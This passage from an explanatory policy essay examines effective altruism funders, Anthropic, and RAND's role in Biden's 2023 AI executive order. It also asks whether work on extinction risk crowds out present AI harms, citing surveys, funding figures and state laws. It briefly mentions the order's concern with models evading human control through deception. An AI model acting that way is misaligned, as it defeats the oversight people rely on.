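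Some of the ties have since ended. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, and Muehlhauser was off Anthropic's board by mid-2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The stake was by then reportedly worth about $500 million. He can no longer profit from it personally, but his charity has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises.

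People have continued to move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Blumenthal had proposed his licensing plan with Senator Josh Hawley. Raji feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help push such a plan through. She said only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further." Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies that have "vast resources," such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, Levine argued, because their less dangerous systems would not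 need a license.

Both could be right about different companies. Suppose a license costs $10 million in testing and legal work. That adds 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $20 million one. If every developer needs a license, small companies are hurt most, as Raji expects. If the rule covers only models that cost more than $100 million, small companies pay nothing, as Levine expects. But when a growing company builds a model just over that threshold, the license adds about 10% to its cost, compared with 1% for the leader's $1 billion model. The rule would then spare small companies but still protect the leaders from their closest competitors.

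The answer depends on where lawmakers set the threshold, whether they raise it as computing gets cheaper, and how much of the cost is the same for every applicant. It also depends on whether officials can refuse a license. A company can raise money to pay a fee, but it can do little about a refusal, and established companies usually know the officials better.

The purpose of some proposals supports Raji's argument. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. The plan would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was not yet final. A rule meant to limit how many organizations have a technology will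 concentrate the market even when it works as planned. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former effective altruist, told Politico that many in the movement think it is safer to have only a few, closely watched companies. Levine's reply does not address that view.

The AI companies disagreed about licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners." Anthropic, which had closer ties to Open Philanthropy than OpenAI did, therefore opposed the policy that Open Philanthropy's funding supposedly promoted for the industry's benefit.

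Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the idea that companies invented the danger to capture regulation. He points out that many of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it has little bearing on Raji's argument, because a rule can have the same effect on competition whether or not its supporters are sincere.

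Companies can also gain from a federal law that overrides stricter state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic draft bill. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have preempted so much state law. He is very worried about catastrophic AI risk, so AI ethics critics are not the only people with this suspicion.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

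President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is the best-documented test of the network's influence. Staff at RAND, by then a major Open Philanthropy grantee, helped write it.

RAND did have access. Matheny had held senior technology posts in the Biden White House until mid-2022, and Alstott had worked with him there. While in government, Matheny also recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the Open Philanthropy-funded center at Georgetown that Matheny had directed. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it each month, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff."

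There is also good evidence that RAND influenced the text. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week." Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny citing Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, on safety and security (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel the month before.

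A RAND spokesman described a smaller role, in which RAND made initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports his remark that RAND's job was to do research and share it with policymakers. The two accounts are compatible, since an initial recommendation can be a written draft. Liberty Nation, a conservative site citing Politico's reporting, quotes an AI researcher who thought RAND was an "influence operation" because it proposed key provisions instead of helping officials with their own priorities. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, reports that some RAND employees also feared RAND had become a vehicle for putting EA's ideas into policy.

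RAND is known to have contributed to one part of a long executive order. *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Section 4 called for guidelines on testing such models and for government tools to evaluate them. It also required developers to report on the models' training and safety test results.

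Other parts addressed the critics' main concerns. Biden set out principles against discrimination in hiring, housing and health care, and against AI that weakens workers' rights or subjects them to undue surveillance. He named the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian had helped write, as a foundation for the civil rights work. Sections 6 and 7 gave agencies specific tasks on workers and civil rights, including issuing guidance on discrimination in hiring and tenant screening.

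The influence on the order's text was much greater than the effect on the outcome. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, ending both the reporting rule and the civil rights tasks. Congress did not pass the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan either, though Alstott and Matheny had both promoted licensing there. Nobody has shown which of the order's provisions the White House would have left out without RAND.

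### When AI fortunes pay for AI safety

Most of the money in the 2023 dispute came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. In future, much more of the funding may come from AI companies. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. According to TNW, she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had a combined $370 billion for philanthropy, and assumed they would give away 10% a year.

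That forecast assumed both companies would sell shares to the public, and so far only Anthropic has. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

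OpenAI had also filed confidentially with regulators by August, according to *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* (Kanchwala, 2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company's finance chief told staff that month to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. On December 4, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) described OpenAI as being in a "down-round trap," meaning it may have to sell shares for less than earlier investors paid.

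Several critics see the new money as a threat. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. This overstates the pattern at Coefficient Giving, where about half of the $2 billion it expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities. The claim fits its AI grants better, because many of them pay to recruit and train people for the funder's own field.

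In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published the day Anthropic went public, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, to restrain those companies. He wants humanists to lead instead.

Berger rejected the impression that his organization was the "Anthropic Foundation," telling Smith, "We're definitely not." He said it had less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others did, and that it shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation, which had hired one of his colleagues. He also said he had "basically no idea" how much would come from Anthropic's donors, whom he described as individuals making their own choices. Moskovitz and Tuna have provided most of the roughly $7 billion the organization has given away, which supports his denial. But Smith calls Coefficient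 Giving a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money, so the label could become more accurate.

TNW also points out that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for checking AI systems. More directly, a safety group that persuaded Congress to impose a costly limit on Anthropic could reduce the wealth of its own donors, and its staff could notice this without anyone threatening the group. Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face does not show how a grantee would act in that position, because the company under investigation was OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. A better test would be whether groups that call for binding limits on Anthropic keep their funding as the company's employees become larger donors. Coefficient Giving could make that easier to judge by publishing how much of its AI budget comes from people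 who own shares in AI companies.

### The same charge from the Trump administration

Officials who want less regulation also accuse this network of capturing policy. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it, and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the administration has since attacked EA for promoting AI "doom." The administration's critics answer that these attacks distract from growing public concern about AI's risks.

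In his 2024 letter to RAND, Cruz had already argued, like Raji, that the policies this network favored would protect established AI companies, and he cited many of the same ties. But he called the harms the order addressed "amorphous" and the planned government safety standards "woke." He also overstated the companies' role by describing Open Philanthropy as their "charitable arm," when its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

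In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) compares EA's "doomers" to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard and says they want to restrict Americans' access to AI. Sankar is a senior executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the government, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome too.

Raji and Sacks both warn that rules written in the name of safety could shut out smaller companies, but they want opposite things from Congress. Raji wants lawmakers to act against bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy by systems already in use, which would mean more duties for the companies that sell them. Sacks thinks the existing state rules go too far. Rejecting licensing and passing nothing else would give Sacks most of what he wants but leave Raji without a federal law against the harms she studies.

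## Does work on extinction risk take attention, money or law away from present harms?

Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian fear that Congress will neglect present harms partly because it is focused on extinction risk. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Venkatasubramanian said lawmakers have a short attention span on technology: "we get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention." If he is right, passing a law about future catastrophes could use up the chance to pass one about bias or surveillance.

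In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Algorithmic Justice League and other civil society groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji worried that this loose alliance had far fewer resources than the network Open Philanthropy funded, whose members she called "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology."

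A group can be outgunned, with fewer people and less money than a rival, without being crowded out, which means having less than it would have had if the rival did not exist. Suppose a Senate committee planned ten hearings on AI, all about present harms. If it gives four of them to extinction instead, present harms have been crowded out. If warnings about extinction persuade it to add six hearings on that subject, present harms still get all ten, although their advocates now have to compete for the senators' interest.

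RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Other defenders go further and say that the concerns reinforce one another, because people who learn one reason to distrust AI companies more readily believe the next. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion toward the future, and politicians legislating for systems that do not exist yet. For each, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

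They found the argument largely unsupported. ChatGPT's success, for example, is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment and for much of the fear. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider useless. They also cite evidence that attention to present harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster without the competition. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

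### Attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three preregistered survey experiments, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance, on 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each study, one group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three groups would read the same kind of prose.

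Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on those ratings. The P value is adjusted for the number of hypotheses in the study, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

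| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
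| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results on immediate risks suggests that existential headlines distract from them. In Study 2, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, but the difference just missed statistical significance and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The only significant result of the seven was in Study 1, where the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

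This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not stop people from caring about bias or lost jobs. But the paper's title goes a little beyond its data, because the experiments cannot rule out a small effect, or a larger one from years of such coverage. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich news article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

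The experiments are also weak evidence about how Congress or foundations behave. A survey participant can rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, but a committee chair with time for one bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. Donors can also fund the staff, lobbyists and expert witnesses who inform legislators about AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether funding and regulators' attention are diverted.

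Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, had once made the distraction argument. When the paper appeared, he wrote that he had been wrong, and that he no longer thought the argument was true of advocacy groups either. He said the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

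Warnings about extinction may not draw much public attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public campaigns. They tested messages on 1,063 people, according to a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that co-wrote the paper. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about risks to jobs and children did best. They suggest using these everyday worries to build demand for regulation. Campaigners who took this advice would publicize present harms, though perhaps only while the message worked.

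Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and counted himself closer to the safety camp, looked for effects beyond public opinion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on his findings. He had five kinds of evidence and considered each weak on its own:

- **Policy.** Biden's order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress introduced bills on present harms. The UK's AI Safety Summit leaned toward catastrophe, which Grunewald counted as some evidence for the critics.
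- **Searches.** Google searches for ethics advocates and organizations mostly held steady or rose after extinction became a news story that spring. Interest in copyright was a possible exception.
- **Followers.** Prominent ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023.
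- **Environmentalism.** Talk of climate catastrophe is a possible parallel, but Grunewald suspected that some conservationists did resent the attention it took from their own causes.

The policy evidence has changed the most. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in 2025, so its civil rights provisions no longer show that the federal government can address extinction risk and present harms at the same time. Funding has grown for both kinds of work. The search and follower counts are from 2023 and are weak evidence of opinion now.

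Venkatasubramanian's prediction has not held up well either. Congress has continued to give AI attention since 2023, but much of that attention has gone to whether to cancel state AI laws, which is not what he wanted.

### Money

In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a joint five-year, $500 million program. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), the foundations want to reduce wealthy AI developers' control over the technology. The MacArthur Foundation lists five areas for grants: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security.

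That is about $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to its AI work in 2025, about three and a half times as much, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be about ten times as much.

These ratios are rough. Humanity AI's members plan both a shared fund and "aligned" grants from their own budgets, so the $500 million may include some grants they would have made anyway. They also give separately to other AI projects. Coefficient's figures are commitments, and some of those grants will be spread over several years.

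Coefficient and Humanity AI also fund different things. Much of Coefficient's money goes to technical research, while Humanity AI's covers artists' copyright and AI in classrooms as well as automated lending decisions. Other large gifts fit neither category. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. That money may help people who are badly off now, but it pays for more AI rather than scrutiny of it.

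Even an exact ratio would only measure the gap between budgets. To show crowding out, a critic would need to find a donor who moved money from ethics to safety, or an ethics group that lost a grant because its funder had switched to extinction risk. The grants to DAIR and the launch of Humanity AI suggest that funding for work on present harms has grown, though funding for safety has grown faster. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also probably wouldn't have funded work on algorithmic bias otherwise, since their organization looks for neglected causes and its main alternatives have been global health and farm animal welfare.

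A funding gap can still hurt the smaller side. If one donor pays for ten experts and another pays for two, the ten can answer more calls from Senate offices and testify at more hearings. A young researcher who would be happy in either field may also choose the one with job openings. Raji's complaint about being outgunned is therefore much better supported than the claim that safety donors took money from the ethics camp.

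Coefficient has also begun to look at effects of AI other than catastrophe. In 2026 Deena Mousa, a program officer there, invited proposals on AI and global health. She was interested in whether new treatments would reach poor people, how the gains from rapid growth might reduce poverty, and what would happen to countries that lose export jobs when companies automate remote work. She wanted research, policy work and practical preparation, such as better capacity for clinical trials.

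This shows that the funder's interest in AI extends beyond extinction risk. It does little to address the critics' main concerns, because the call is mostly about what more powerful AI might do to poorer countries. Someone studying a biased hiring tool in Ohio could apply, since work on rich countries is eligible, but they would have to connect the project to much larger changes in health or the economy.

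### Law

Colorado's AI Act was the most ambitious American attempt to regulate the harms that Raji studies. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law when legislators passed it in May 2024. It covered AI used for important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, insurance, education and finance. It would have required companies to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which a system treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex.

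Those duties never took effect. Industry fought the law, Governor Jared Polis had reservations about it, and the state postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later and argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

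Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Its terms, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), apply from January 1, 2027. Companies must tell people when they use an automated system for such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for human review and correct any false data. Developers must document their systems' intended uses and known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

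Colorado's legislature passed the replacement by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) shows that the ACLU of Colorado and the state's technology association both testified for it. Consumer Reports, a labor union and the research institute Data & Society wanted changes, as did the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that legislators had removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The US Chamber of Commerce has since asked for at least another year before companies must comply with the state's detailed rules (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

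The law's main opponents were therefore businesses, a hesitant governor and the Trump administration. Musk's company xAI sells an AI model and had an ordinary commercial reason to sue, though critics of longtermism can fairly point out that Musk has praised that philosophy. The government's case against the law had nothing to do with extinction.

Laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, have fared better. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It requires developers to adopt transparency, safety and accountability measures, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). AI Law Tracker lists New York's RAISE Act, also on frontier safety, as taking effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's replacement law.

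Colorado more likely dropped its duty to prevent discrimination because of the law's breadth than because of crowding out. The law applied to employers, lenders and hospitals across the economy, which gave it many more opponents than a law for a handful of AI developers. A critic could still see crowding out in the fact that the frontier laws are in place, but frontier bills have met similar resistance. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill on catastrophic risks, partly because of the burden on AI companies, and David Sacks's attack on Anthropic in 2025 was also about state regulation. Some laws on present harms have also passed. Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in the same period as his veto, and an Illinois law on AI in employment has been in force since January 2026.

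Federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules, threatens both kinds of law. A 2025 budget bill would have frozen state AI regulation for ten years. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reports that more than 50 groups, including the NAACP and Color of Change, asked senators to remove the freeze. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which organized their letter, named Colorado's act among the laws at stake. In a letter from the National Consumer Law Center (2025), another coalition both warned of the industry's "unpredictable safety risks" and defended civil rights protections. The Senate rejected the freeze 99 to 1.

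Preemption was soon proposed again. That November more than 250 organizations opposed adding it to the annual defense bill, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). In a December letter from Transparency International U.S. (2025), a whistleblower coalition supported federal protection for AI whistleblowers but refused to accept preemption in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the bill did too little about "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

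The two camps have opposed some of the same proposals, much as Narayanan described. This is weaker evidence of a working alliance, because groups can oppose the same bill for different reasons and without coordinating.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the dispute over state AI laws as of late November. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed a statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, and EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. The leading bill in Congress was the FRONTIER Act, also from Obernolte and Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could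 still regulate the companies and people who use AI.

Under that wording, states would lose more freedom to copy California's frontier law than to stop employers from using biased software, which is nearly the reverse of what the critics feared. But courts could read "developer" broadly enough to cover the company that sells the software to employers. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one, and Democrats will control the House from January. If negotiators instead gave up state civil rights protections to win federal rules on frontier models, Congress would have used its "one shot" in the way Venkatasubramanian warned about.
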